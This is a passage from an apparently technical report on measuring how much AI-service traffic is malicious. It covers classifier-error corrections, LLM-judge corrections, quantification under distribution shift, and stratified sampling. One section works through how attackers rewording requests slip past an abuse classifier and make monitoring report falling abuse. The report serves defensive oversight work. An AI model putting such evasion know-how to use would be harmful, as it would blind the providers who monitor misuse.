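The common remedy for a negative estimate is to report zero instead, which is called truncation. Lee and colleagues do this to the ends of their interval. Truncation is harmless for a single interval, but it makes point estimates too high on average, because it raises the estimates that fall below zero and leaves the overestimates unchanged. If many services of the example's size had no abuse, and each measured its false positive rate on 10,000 conversations, about half would get a negative estimate. After truncation, the average estimate across all the services would be 0.035%, or about 3,500 malicious conversations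 a day per service, when the true number is zero.

A Bayesian analysis avoids the problem by ruling out impossible values. The analyst chooses prior distributions for the prevalence and both error rates, describing which values seem plausible before seeing the data, and then uses the data to update all three together. Suppose reviewers found 50 false positives in 10,000 benign conversations. With flat priors, which treat all values between 0% and 100% as equally plausible, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 0.01% to 0.26%. The lower end depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who thought very low values more likely would get a lower one, and there are too few labels here to show which prior is right.

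Both remedies can hide a useful warning. If the provider had measured its false positive rate on 500,000 conversations and still got an estimate of −0.03%, the estimate would be about two standard errors below zero. That could be bad luck, but more likely the false positive rate has changed since the provider measured it. So it seems best to publish the raw estimate next to the truncated or Bayesian one.

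### Corrections for language models that judge

Most of the recent work on this correction is about using an LLM to judge whether another model's answers are correct. Developers often report the share of answers the judge approves, which is classify and count with "correct" in place of "malicious". The paper by Lee and colleagues, first published in November 2025, proposed the Rogan-Gladen correction as the standard remedy.

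The correction was tested in simulations with 1,000 answers to be judged, 200 human labels, and a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two types of error cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is tolerable for a win rate near 50% and useless for a prevalence near 0.1%.

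Lee and colleagues also worked out how to divide a labelling budget. The developer labels a small pilot set, perhaps ten items of each kind, and uses the judge's error rates on it to decide how many more of each to label. Translated to abuse detection, their rule is

benign labels ÷ malicious labels ≈ (1/flag rate − 1) × √(false positive rate ÷ miss rate)

The miss rate is the share of malicious items that the classifier passes. For the running example, the rule gives about 27 benign labels for each malicious one, while minimising the variance formula directly gives about 176. They differ because the rule uses the flag rate in place of the prevalence. This works when the classifier's errors are small compared with the prevalence, but here the flag rate is almost six times the prevalence. On a budget of 500,000 labels, the two ratios give nearly the same precision, but the provider would need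 to find nearly 18,000 malicious conversations under the rule and fewer than 3,000 under the direct calculation.

According to the paper, the correction is worth the trouble only if the classifier is accurate enough. Otherwise, since people have to label a sample anyway, they can count the malicious items in that sample and ignore the classifier. None of the seven LLM judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. By the same criterion, the classifier in the running example would need a false positive rate below about 0.05%, a tenth of its actual rate.

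### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels differently. It never estimates sensitivity or the false positive rate. Reviewers label a random sample of the traffic, and the analyst measures how far the classifier's count is off in that sample, then subtracts the difference:

prevalence = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in sample − malicious share of sample)

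Say the provider in the running example labels 100,000 random conversations and finds 110 malicious ones, while the classifier flags 600. The classifier's count is too high by 490, or 0.49% of the sample. Subtracting this from the overall flag rate of 0.58% gives a prevalence of 0.09%.

A tuned version, known as PPI++, starts from the labels and makes a smaller adjustment:

prevalence = malicious share of sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in sample)

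λ (lambda) sets the weight given to the flags. At 1, the formula is the plain version, and at 0 the flags have no effect. When far more traffic has flags than labels, the best value is the share of flagged items that are malicious minus the share of unflagged items that are. In the example this is about 0.14. The sample had slightly more flagged conversations than expected, so it probably had slightly too many malicious ones too, and the estimate moves from 0.110% to 0.107%. The plain version overcorrects because it counts every surplus flag as a surplus malicious conversation, when most flags are false.

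Chen, Lu and colleagues (January 2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that the tuned version is as precise as any method can be with the same data. They also tested the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for only 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned version and 0.35 to 0.44 for the plain one. For Rogan-Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which covers most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

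Their judges were weak and their simulated prevalences ran from 10% to 90%, so the widths don't apply to rare abuse. The variance formulas still apply, and the second column of the table below uses them for the running example with 100,000 fresh random labels. Only the tuned version beats the labels alone, and only by very little. The last two columns show what each method would estimate if the provider kept using the old labels after something had changed.

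| Method | Standard error with fresh labels | Old labels, after abuse doubles to 0.20% | Old labels, after the false positive rate rises to 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.010 points | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.028 points | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 0.023 points | 0.18% | 0.15% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.009 points | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Rogan-Gladen is the least precise method when the labels are fresh, but it is the only one that fully detects the doubling of abuse when they are old. Lee and colleagues make this the main argument for it. In their simulations, the true accuracy was 50% while the accuracy in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. The tuned method misses most of the doubling because it gives the flags so little weight. In the last column, where the true prevalence is still 0.10%, that low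 weight helps the tuned method, while Rogan-Gladen shows an increase in abuse that never happened. A provider with old labels sees only that the flag rate has risen, so it can't tell whether abuse has doubled or stayed the same.

The case for Rogan-Gladen depends on the classifier's error rates staying constant, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that they often don't. Fiedler measured LLM judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, the same number that Rogan-Gladen divides by. J is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's.

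Using one set of error rates for both models can then bias the comparison more than leaving the scores uncorrected. This happened in one of Fiedler's simulations, where the two models' accuracies differed by 5 points and the judge's J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. On the real biology questions, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. An AI provider takes a similar risk if it measures a classifier's error rates on its chat application and uses them to correct counts from its API, or measures them before a model launch and uses them afterward.

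Fiedler recommends checking J, and how much it varies, before trusting any corrected estimate. For rare abuse, this check is necessary but not nearly enough. The classifier in the running example has a J of 0.795, higher than any judge in Fiedler's biology and mathematics tests, but its correction still fails if the false positive rate changes by a tenth of a percentage point. The size of that change relative to the prevalence matters more than the size of J.

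### A detector that flags nothing

All of these corrections work only if the flags carry some information. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which the flags carried none. The researchers generated test conversations with an AI agent they work on, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand, and an automated gate decided whether each conversation passed. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as phantom items in the cart or an order that the customer could not confirm.

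With a flag rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is zero minus the false positive rate, so the estimate can't be above zero whatever the sensitivity is. If every flag is zero, the flags also add no information to prediction-powered inference, and its estimate is the malicious share of the labelled sample.

The fault was in the scoring sheet and the gate, not really in the language model. An LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Its scoring sheet had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and confirmations under brand voice. Nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

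For defects of this kind, the gate was no more likely to fail a bad conversation than a good one. Its sensitivity equalled its false positive rate, so the correction formula, which divides by the difference between them, would divide by zero. This would have been true at any flag rate. In an earlier corpus of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, nearly a third, and in every one the agent had returned no response. Like the zero count, the 121 failures don't measure cart or confirmation defects, though they are easier to mistake for such a measurement.

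Zhang and colleagues show how large the correction can be when a detector does catch something. If it flags 10% of conversations and has a sensitivity of around 20%, the true rate of defects is between 29% and 56%, depending on the false positive rate. They call this a rough illustration because they didn't measure the false positive rate, and they based the sensitivity on the share of recurring problems caught rather than the share of conversations. The human count is also uncertain, and probably too low. When two annotators independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were flagged by both.

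## Quantification learning and changing traffic

The corrections described so far start from a yes-or-no flag. Machine learning researchers have since developed methods that use more of a classifier's output, in a field they call quantification. They treat it as separate from classification because a classifier can label items well and still count them badly. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that looks for solar panels in satellite pictures of roofs. It correctly labels 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without. In a town where 100 of 1,000 roofs have panels, it counts 125. In a city ten times the size, it counts 1,250 instead of 1,000, so more pictures don't reduce the 25% overcount.

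A poor classifier can also give an accurate count if its errors cancel out. Suppose a classifier caught only 10% of the malicious conversations in the running example and wrongly flagged 0.09% of the benign ones. It would flag 1,000 malicious conversations and 9,000 benign ones, and the total of 10,000 would match the true number of malicious conversations. But if abuse doubled, the classifier's count would rise by only about 10%.

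*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) credits George Forman with naming the task in 2005. Forman wanted to estimate from technical support logs what kinds of help a customer service desk would need. In 2008 he defined *quantification* as estimating the number of cases in each class of a new data set without a large labelled sample drawn at random from it, a definition quoted in *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016). Forman's adjusted count is a rediscovery of the Rogan-Gladen formula, which *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) traces further back, to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck.

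### Using many thresholds

Most classifiers compute a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and flag an item if the score passes a threshold. To make the methods easy to follow by hand, suppose the classifier in the running example sorts conversations into three bands by score and flags the top two.

| Band | Share of malicious conversations | Share of benign conversations | Conversations per day |
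|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.05% | 9,995 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.45% | 47,955 |
| Low (not flagged) | 20% | 99.5% | 9,942,050 |

The provider could instead flag only the high band. Sensitivity would fall to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.05%, but the adjusted count would still be 10,000. The stricter threshold is safer when abuse is rare, because an error in the false positive rate distorts the estimate less. If the false positive rate were a tenth higher than the provider believed, the estimate would be 16,300 at the original threshold but only 11,000 at the stricter one.

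Forman proposed several rules for picking a threshold, and also a method, median sweep, that avoids picking one. Median sweep computes an adjusted count at every threshold, keeps those where sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by more than 25 percentage points, and takes their median. The adjustment divides by that difference, so the discarded estimates are the ones most likely to be far off. Kloos and colleagues consider the 25-point cut-off rather arbitrary. Their alternative, continuous sweep, fits a smooth curve to the scores of each class, averages the adjusted counts over a continuous range of thresholds, and chooses the cut-off that minimises the variance of the result.

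Neither cut-off suits rare abuse very well. Median sweep would discard a very strict threshold that catches 20% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.01% of benign ones. But with 10,000 benign and 100 malicious labels, the variance formula from the previous section gives that threshold a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, against 0.089 for the original threshold, which median sweep keeps. Continuous sweep calculates its cut-off as if the prevalence were 50%, because Kloos and colleagues found that prevalence hardly affected the variance. Their simulations used prevalences of 30%, 50% and 90%. At 0.1%, nearly all of the variance comes from false positives, so the best cut-off is probably quite different.

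### Updating scores and prevalence in turn

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published another influential method in 2002. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating unknowns that depend on each other, in this case the prevalence of abuse in the new traffic and the probability that each conversation is malicious. For example, if abuse has doubled since last month, scores calibrated to last month's traffic are too low, but the provider needs correct scores to measure the increase.

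The method starts from the old prevalence and repeats two updates:

1. Adjust every score to fit the current estimate of prevalence.
2. Take the average of the adjusted scores as the new estimate.

In the notation of Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, the first update amounts to

adjusted score = a × score ÷ [a × score + b × (1 − score)]

where a is the current estimate divided by the old prevalence, and b is (1 − current estimate) divided by (1 − old prevalence).

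Suppose the scores were right when the prevalence was 0.1%. They were then about 50% in the high band, where 5,000 of 9,995 conversations were malicious, 6.3% in the middle band and 0.02% in the low band. Now abuse doubles to 20,000 conversations a day. The high band grows to 14,990 conversations and the middle band to 50,910, while the low band shrinks to 9,934,100. The first four rounds give:

| Round | High score | Middle score | Low score | Estimated malicious conversations |
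|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0.020% | 12,700 |
| 2 | 55.9% | 7.8% | 0.026% | 14,900 |
| 3 | 59.9% | 9.0% | 0.030% | 16,600 |
| 4 | 62.4% | 10.0% | 0.033% | 17,700 |

In the first round a and b are both 1, so the scores don't change and the estimate is their average. Some researchers stop there and call the method probabilistic classify and count, but here it captures only about a quarter of the increase. Each later round closes roughly a third of the remaining gap, and after ten rounds the estimate is within 1% of 20,000.

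The EM method depends on calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 6% of the conversations with a score of 6% are malicious. As González and colleagues point out, calibration is always relative to a particular body of data, so scores that are calibrated at one prevalence are generally not calibrated at another. The EM method corrects for that change, but it can't correct scores that were wrong to begin with, and it can make the error worse. Suppose the low band has a score of 0.03% when it should have 0.02%, and abuse has stayed at 0.1%. The plain average of the scores is 0.11%, which is 10% too high, but after repeated updates the EM estimate settles at about 0.144%, which is 44% too high.

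An error of that size would be hard to spot, because 10,000 conversations from the low band would contain only two or three malicious ones. Errors that affect all the scores in the same way are easier to fix. Igiraneza and colleagues recalibrated the scores on labelled data before running the EM method, and the method still performed well when they deliberately raised all the scores.

### Matching the distribution of scores

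A third family of methods estimates the malicious share of traffic from the distribution of scores. The provider keeps one histogram of scores for malicious conversations and another for benign ones, then looks for the mixture of the two that best matches the histogram of today's traffic. The estimate is the malicious share of that mixture.

On the day abuse doubled, the provider would see 14,990 conversations in the high band and 50,910 in the middle one. A mixture that is 0.1% malicious would put 9,995 and 47,955 conversations in those bands, which is too few in both. A 0.3% mixture would put 19,985 and 53,865 there, which is too many. A 0.2% mixture matches both observed counts.

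Real traffic never matches exactly, so these methods need a measure of distance between histograms. HDy, from González-Castro and colleagues, uses the Hellinger distance. DyS lets the analyst choose another measure, and KDEy replaces the histograms with smooth curves. Precise Quantifier, from Igiraneza and colleagues, is a related Bayesian method. It estimates the two reference histograms and the prevalence together, so its interval for the prevalence also reflects how few labels went into the histograms. It sets the bands so that each holds the same number of labelled items. With equal-width bands, the estimates got worse as the researchers pushed the scores upward.

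### The assumption they share

All these methods assume prior probability shift, which means that classes can become more or less common while the items within each class keep the same character. If X is the content of a conversation and Y is its class, malicious or benign, the assumption is

P_old(Y) ≠ P_new(Y), but P_old(X | Y) = P_new(X | Y)

If the proportions of malicious and benign conversations have changed since last month but the mix of conversations within each class has not, the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same at every threshold, and the old histograms remain valid.

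Even when the assumption holds, unlabelled traffic can't replace labels. Vaz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method's squared error can shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of labelled items, however many unlabelled items there are. A provider with ten million conversations a day and 1,000 labels is therefore limited mainly by the labels.

### Benchmarks

The best-known benchmark is LeQua, which Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021), in *LeQua@CLEF2022*, describe as the first competition devoted to quantification. They say the field is about characterising a whole set of items rather than finding particular ones. In the two-class task, entrants get 5,000 labelled Amazon reviews and then estimate the share of positive reviews in each of 5,000 test samples. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The 2022 figures come from Kloos and colleagues, who ran four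 methods on that year's data, and the 2024 figures come from *An Overview of LeQua 2024* by Esuli, Moreo and colleagues.

| Method | 2022 data | 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | – | 8.0 |
| Adjusted count | – | 2.6 |
| Median sweep | 2.9 | – |
| Continuous sweep | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| DyS | 2.5 | – |
| EM | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| KDEy | – | 2.0 |

Any correction is far better than none, and the choice among the better methods matters little. The organisers of the 2024 edition call two-class quantification almost a "solved problem".

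That may be true of product reviews, but the benchmark provides very little evidence about rare abuse. The organisers drew each sample's prevalence at random from the full range from 0% to 100%. Each sample has 250 reviews, so the lowest prevalence above zero is 0.4%, four times the 0.1% in the running example. An average error of 2 percentage points is twenty times the prevalence in that example, and relative errors in the 2024 results were largest at the extremes of the range.

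González and colleagues tested prevalences from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. When the prevalence in the test data differed from that in the training data by 50 points, classify and count was off by about 17 points on average, the adjusted count by 9 and the EM method by less than 3. The adjusted count occasionally made very large errors, but only when one class made up just 2% of the training data. That class had 100 examples among 5,000 items, too few to estimate its error rate reliably. A provider that trains on a random sample of its traffic would have even fewer malicious examples, about five in 5,000.

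Igiraneza and colleagues used smaller steps, with 101 prevalences from 0% to 100%, but their own test sets still had nothing between 0% and 1%. They compared methods by average error, by the width of their 90% intervals, and by how often those intervals contained the true prevalence. Precise Quantifier generally gave the narrowest intervals that were still reliable. The EM method came second, though its errors were often slightly smaller. Precise Quantifier's advantage appeared when the classifier was strong and there was more than one labelled item for every two unlabelled. A provider with 100,000 labels and a day's traffic of 10,000,000 conversations has a far lower ratio, with one labelled conversation for every hundred unlabelled.

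### When the classes themselves change

In most of these benchmarks, prior probability shift holds because the researchers picked reviews at random from each class until they had the proportions they wanted. Traffic to an AI service doesn't arise this way, and malicious users have a reason to change what their requests look like.

Suppose attackers in the running example learn to reword half of their requests so that these land in the low band. There are still 10,000 malicious conversations a day, but the classifier now catches 4,000 instead of 8,000, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40%. The provider doesn't know this. It sees flags fall from 57,950 to 53,950 and applies the old error rates:

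(0.5395% − 0.5%) ÷ (80% − 0.5%) = 0.0497%

The estimate is about 5,000 malicious conversations, half the true number, and the provider would probably conclude that its safeguards were deterring abuse. The more advanced methods would not help. The adjusted count for the high band alone, EM and histogram matching all give about 5,000 too. These methods all rely on the same outdated assumptions about what malicious conversations look like, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right.

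In a worse case, abuse could double to 20,000 conversations while sensitivity halved. The classifier would then flag 57,900 conversations, only 50 fewer than before. The provider would estimate 9,900 abusive conversations and see almost no change.

The malicious class can also change without anyone trying to evade detection. Suppose 7,500 of the 10,000 malicious conversations are about phishing, and the classifier catches 95% of them. The other 2,500 are about malware, and it catches 35% of those. Overall sensitivity is 80%, as before. If malware conversations triple and phishing stays the same, abuse rises by 50%, to 15,000 conversations, but the adjusted count rises only to 12,200. González and colleagues describe the same problem in plankton counts, where researchers group many species into broad classes and one species within a class may bloom. If the groups within a class can be identified,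 the problem reduces to prior probability shift, so a provider that labels phishing and malware separately could estimate each with its own error rates.

Changes in the benign class tend to push the estimate the other way. New legitimate uses appear constantly on an AI service, and some resemble abuse. If a company starts using the service for 5,000 authorised penetration tests a day, and these receive the same scores as attacks, the estimate rises from 10,000 to 15,000 even though abuse has not increased.

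A provider may also change its definition of malicious use, as Anthropic did when it allowed Claude Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The same conversation then belongs to a different class. González and colleagues call this concept shift, and they knew of no quantification method designed for it. They argue that any remedy must give the model information about the change, possibly as new labels. Their experiments also covered changes in the mix of content, and they found no method robust to every kind of shift they simulated.

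### Checking whether the assumption still holds

Vaz and colleagues offer a partial answer. They show that the adjusted count, and a broader group of methods they call ratio estimators, need only a weaker assumption:

P_old(score | Y) = P_new(score | Y)

The content of malicious or benign conversations can change without affecting the estimate, as long as the scores within each class are distributed as before. For example, attackers could switch from English to French if the classifier handled both languages equally well. Something similar may have happened in one task of the 2024 LeQua competition. The training reviews were 90% about books and 10% about electronics, and the organisers varied this mix in the test samples, but the EM method's average error was only 2.0 points. The organisers suspect that the change had little effect because their numerical representation of the reviews captured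 sentiment more than topic.

The weaker assumption is also easier to test. If it holds, some mixture of the two old score distributions must match the new one. The test finds the closest mixture and measures the remaining gap. It then simulates data in which the assumption holds to see how often chance would produce a gap at least that large.

In the running example, this could catch some changes in benign traffic. Suppose a new coding tool adds 5,000 benign conversations a day to the middle band and none to the high band. The adjusted count is 10,000 if the provider uses only the high band and 16,300 if it uses both, and no mixture matches both bands. The mismatch would be obvious if the old histogram were based on 500,000 benign labels, but not if it were based on 10,000, because the provider's estimate of how many benign conversations belong in the middle band would then have a standard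 error of about 6,700.

But the test would miss the attackers who reworded half their requests. The resulting traffic is almost exactly what the provider would see if abuse had really halved. The best-fitting mixture is off by about 13 conversations in each of the upper bands, far less than the random variation from day to day. Vaz and colleagues give an extreme example in which all the new benign items score as the old malicious ones did, and the test finds a perfect match at a prevalence of 100%. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the old error rates still apply, especially when abusers are trying to resemble ordinary users, although failing it is good evidence that they no longer do.

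Labelling a fresh sample of current traffic can reveal changes that the classifier's scores don't show. If the provider labelled 100,000 random conversations after the attackers changed their wording, it would find about 100 malicious ones, while the adjusted count would predict 50. The classifier would have flagged about 40 of the 100, not the expected 80. Labelling 20,000 conversations would give only a rough estimate of the prevalence, but it would usually be enough to show that the classifier was missing more than expected, with about 8 of 20 malicious conversations flagged instead of 16.

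Vaz and colleagues also average the ratio estimator's result with an estimate from fresh labels, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. When the two are about equally accurate, the average has an error about 30% smaller than either alone. In their experiments, 10 to 50 fresh labels were enough to improve the estimate, but the prevalences were between 10% and 50%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 50 conversations would contain no malicious ones 95% of the time.

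The weights also depend on the weak assumption. If attackers have changed their behavior, the weights underestimate the ratio estimator's error and give it too much influence. A provider should therefore compare the two estimates before averaging them. If they differ by much more than chance would explain, it is safer to use the fresh labels alone and measure the classifier's error rates again.

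## Sampling traffic when malicious requests are rare

A provider can estimate prevalence without relying on its classifier or last month's error rates by having reviewers label conversations drawn at random from its sampling frame (the traffic it can access). The estimate is the malicious share of the sample. If we assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes, attackers can't bias this estimate by rewording their requests, because rewording doesn't change a conversation's chance of being sampled. The method is expensive because nearly all the conversations reviewers label are benign.

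In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, and the earlier formula for the standard error of a proportion applies. In the running example, labeling 105,000 conversations would identify about 105 malicious ones. The standard error is 0.00975 percentage points, or 975 of the day's 10,000,000 conversations, so a typical 95% interval would be about 8,100 to 11,900 malicious conversations.

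When abuse is rare, the relative error depends almost entirely on the number of malicious conversations in the sample. The standard error, as a share of the estimate, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that number. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube samples its videos, says that keeping the error to 20% or less takes roughly 100 violating videos. The rarer the violations, the more labels it takes to find that many. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates how many randomly sampled items must be labeled for an estimate to have a 95% chance of falling within a given percentage of the true value. The first two rows below come from that paper, and the third applies the same formula to a lower prevalence.

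| Prevalence | Labels for an error within 20% | Labels for an error within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |
| 0.001% | 9.6 million | 38.4 million |

If each label takes a minute, the 95,941 labels would take about 1,600 hours, which a large company could manage occasionally. The 9.6 million labels would take 160,000 hours.

### When the sample contains no abuse

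A small sample will often contain no malicious conversations. The estimated prevalence and its calculated standard error are then both zero, even though the true prevalence may not be. The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If n random labels turn up nothing, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is about 3/n, because the chance of drawing n benign conversations in a row, (1 − prevalence)ⁿ, falls to 5% at about that prevalence. So 3,000 labels with no abuse among them rule out a prevalence much above 0.1%, and it would take 300,000 to rule out one above 0.001%.

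*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes some Facebook policies whose violations had a prevalence between 0.001% and 0.01%. The company collected only about 1,000 labels per policy each day, and on many days reviewers found no violations, even though the company chose carefully which items to label. For these policies, it reported an upper limit to regulators, with a 97.5% probability that the true prevalence was no higher.

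The company's previous method, bootstrapping, redraws samples from the labelled data many times to see how much the estimate varies. If the data contain no violations, every redrawn sample gives an estimate of zero. One of the replacements sorts content into buckets by classifier score and adds a fraction of an imaginary violation to each bucket, so that finding no violations in a bucket no longer counts as proof that it has none. An upper limit still isn't an estimate of abuse, because in the simple case covered by the rule of three, doubling the number of labels halves the limit even if abuse hasn't changed.

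### Sampling flagged and unflagged traffic separately

A provider can get more from the same number of labels by dividing its traffic into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. In this stratified sampling, the estimate weights each stratum by its size:

prevalence = sum over strata of (stratum's share of traffic × malicious share of its sample)

An obvious choice is to put flagged conversations in one stratum and unflagged ones in the other. The classifier's mistakes don't bias the result, because reviewers still decide what is malicious. As Wei and colleagues point out, a poor classifier only makes the method less efficient. Here is what the running example would look like, on average, with 5,000 labels for flagged conversations and 100,000 for unflagged ones:

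| Stratum | Conversations | Labels | Malicious in sample | Estimated malicious | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57,950 | 5,000 | 690 | 8,000 | 280 |
| Unflagged | 9,942,050 | 100,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 105,000 | 710 | 10,000 | 530 |

The standard error has fallen from 975 to about 530. A simple random sample would need about 360,000 labels to do as well.

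About 70% of the remaining variance (the squared standard error) comes from the unflagged stratum, although it contains only a fifth of the malicious conversations. Only 2,000 of its 9.9 million conversations are malicious, so the sample includes about 20 of them. Each represents 99 conversations on the service, so finding five more by chance would add about 500 to the estimated total. Labelling every flagged conversation would raise the standard error to about 650, because it would leave only 47,050 labels for the unflagged stratum.

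The best division of labels is known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

labels in a stratum ∝ size of the stratum × √(malicious share × benign share)

The right-hand side is 57,950 × 0.345, or about 20,000, for the flagged stratum and 9,942,050 × 0.0142, or about 141,000, for the unflagged stratum. The flagged conversations should therefore get about an eighth of the labels, or 13,000, and the unflagged ones 92,000. This reduces the standard error to about 500, which is only slightly better than the first attempt.

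However, the rule uses the malicious share of each stratum, which the provider is trying to estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring a deployed classifier, because learning the variances would itself take many labels. Wei and colleagues instead label a small pilot sample in each stratum, add one imaginary violation and one imaginary benign item, and use the result to allocate the remaining labels. In simulations with comments from news sites, the best version of this method saved up to half the labels, and on six Reddit forums it saved between 15% and 42%.

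Violations made up at least 1.5% of the comments on those forums, so even a small pilot would find some. In the running example, a pilot of 50 unflagged conversations would almost certainly find none. The imaginary violation would make the unflagged stratum look almost 2% malicious, and the provider would assign too few labels to flagged conversations, resulting in a standard error of about 670. A pilot of 1,000 would probably find none either, but the resulting allocation would be close enough to the best one to reduce the standard error to about 515. Because the allocation doesn't have to be exact, the objection from Marsigli and Lopez de Haro is less serious here than it sounds.

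Splitting the unflagged stratum could reduce the standard error further. Suppose the million unflagged conversations with the highest classifier scores contain 1,500 of the 2,000 malicious ones that the classifier missed. Making that million a third stratum and allocating the sample optimally would give a standard error of about 390. This works only if the missed conversations tend to score higher than ordinary ones, which a skilled attacker will try to prevent.

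A stratified estimate also remains unbiased when attackers change their behavior. When the attackers in the previous section reworded half their requests, the corrected flag count fell to about 5,000 malicious conversations, although the true number was still 10,000. A stratified sample with 100,000 unflagged conversations would find about 60 malicious ones among them, three times as many as before, and its estimate would still average 10,000. The standard error would rise to about 800.

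### Why checking flagged items is not enough

Measuring a detector only on flagged items is convenient because reviewers often read those items anyway. Meta's *Precision*, a page updated in December 2025, describes such a check for Facebook and Instagram. Meta samples content it has acted on, has people label it, and estimates what percentage actually broke the rules. Two people may review an item, with a third to break ties.

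Labeling only flagged conversations is a sound way to measure precision, but it can't measure sensitivity, however many the provider labels. If the classifier in the running example had missed 40,000 malicious conversations instead of 2,000, its sensitivity would be 17% instead of 80%, but a sample of 5,000 flagged conversations would still contain about 690 malicious ones. The provider needs the unflagged sample to distinguish these two cases. With the 105,000 stratified labels in the running example, it would estimate a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 87%.

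Wei and colleagues built a crude keyword filter to show how misleading other measures can be. Its precision was 58%, and nearly 95% of its decisions were correct because most comments are harmless, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

Researchers rarely label much unflagged traffic. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from 2023 in which people tried out and compared chatbots. The study looked for users mistreating the model, including through insults, threats, attempts to override its rules, and pressure for sexual content. It used two detectors, a list of text patterns and OpenAI's moderation classifier, and at least one of them flagged 4.96% of users' messages. After adjusting a narrower set of flags for false positives, the researchers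 estimated detected mistreatment at 0.90% of messages.

One of the researchers then labelled 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 30.6%). Taken at face value, the interval would mean that undetected mistreatment made up between 5% and 29% of all messages, many times the 0.90% the detectors found.

The probe can't support a figure like that. The 29 messages were the first in a list of 300, and all came from one part of the dataset, so they were not a random sample. Three of the four missed cases were templates, and people on the site reused templates heavily, so a few popular ones could have inflated the count. Zeng and colleagues describe the interval as nominal for this reason and conclude that they have estimated precision well but not recall. The probe is still decent evidence that the detectors missed a lot.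 If the 300 messages had been a random sample with the same share of missed cases, labelling all of them would have narrowed the interval to about 10% to 18%. The study used 551 labels to measure the precision of its pattern list alone, whereas under Neyman's rule, more than 90% of the labels would have gone to unflagged messages.

### Drawing risky items more often

Stratified sampling gives every conversation within a stratum the same chance of selection, while unequal-probability sampling gives each conversation its own chance, usually a higher one if a classifier scores it as risky. The sample then contains a larger share of risky conversations than the traffic does. The analyst corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting, in which a conversation with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much.

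Pinterest has used a system of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues give the formula for an item's weight in the draw:

weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵞ + ε)

The score comes from the company's safety models. The exponent ν (nu) controls how strongly the sampling favors popular items, and γ (gamma) controls how strongly it favors risky ones. The small constant ε (epsilon) gives even an item with a score near zero some chance of selection. New items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. An item's selection probability is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

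Reviewers, or in practice a language model, then label each sampled item 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The prevalence comes from the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator:

prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ selection probability) ÷ sum of (views ÷ selection probability)

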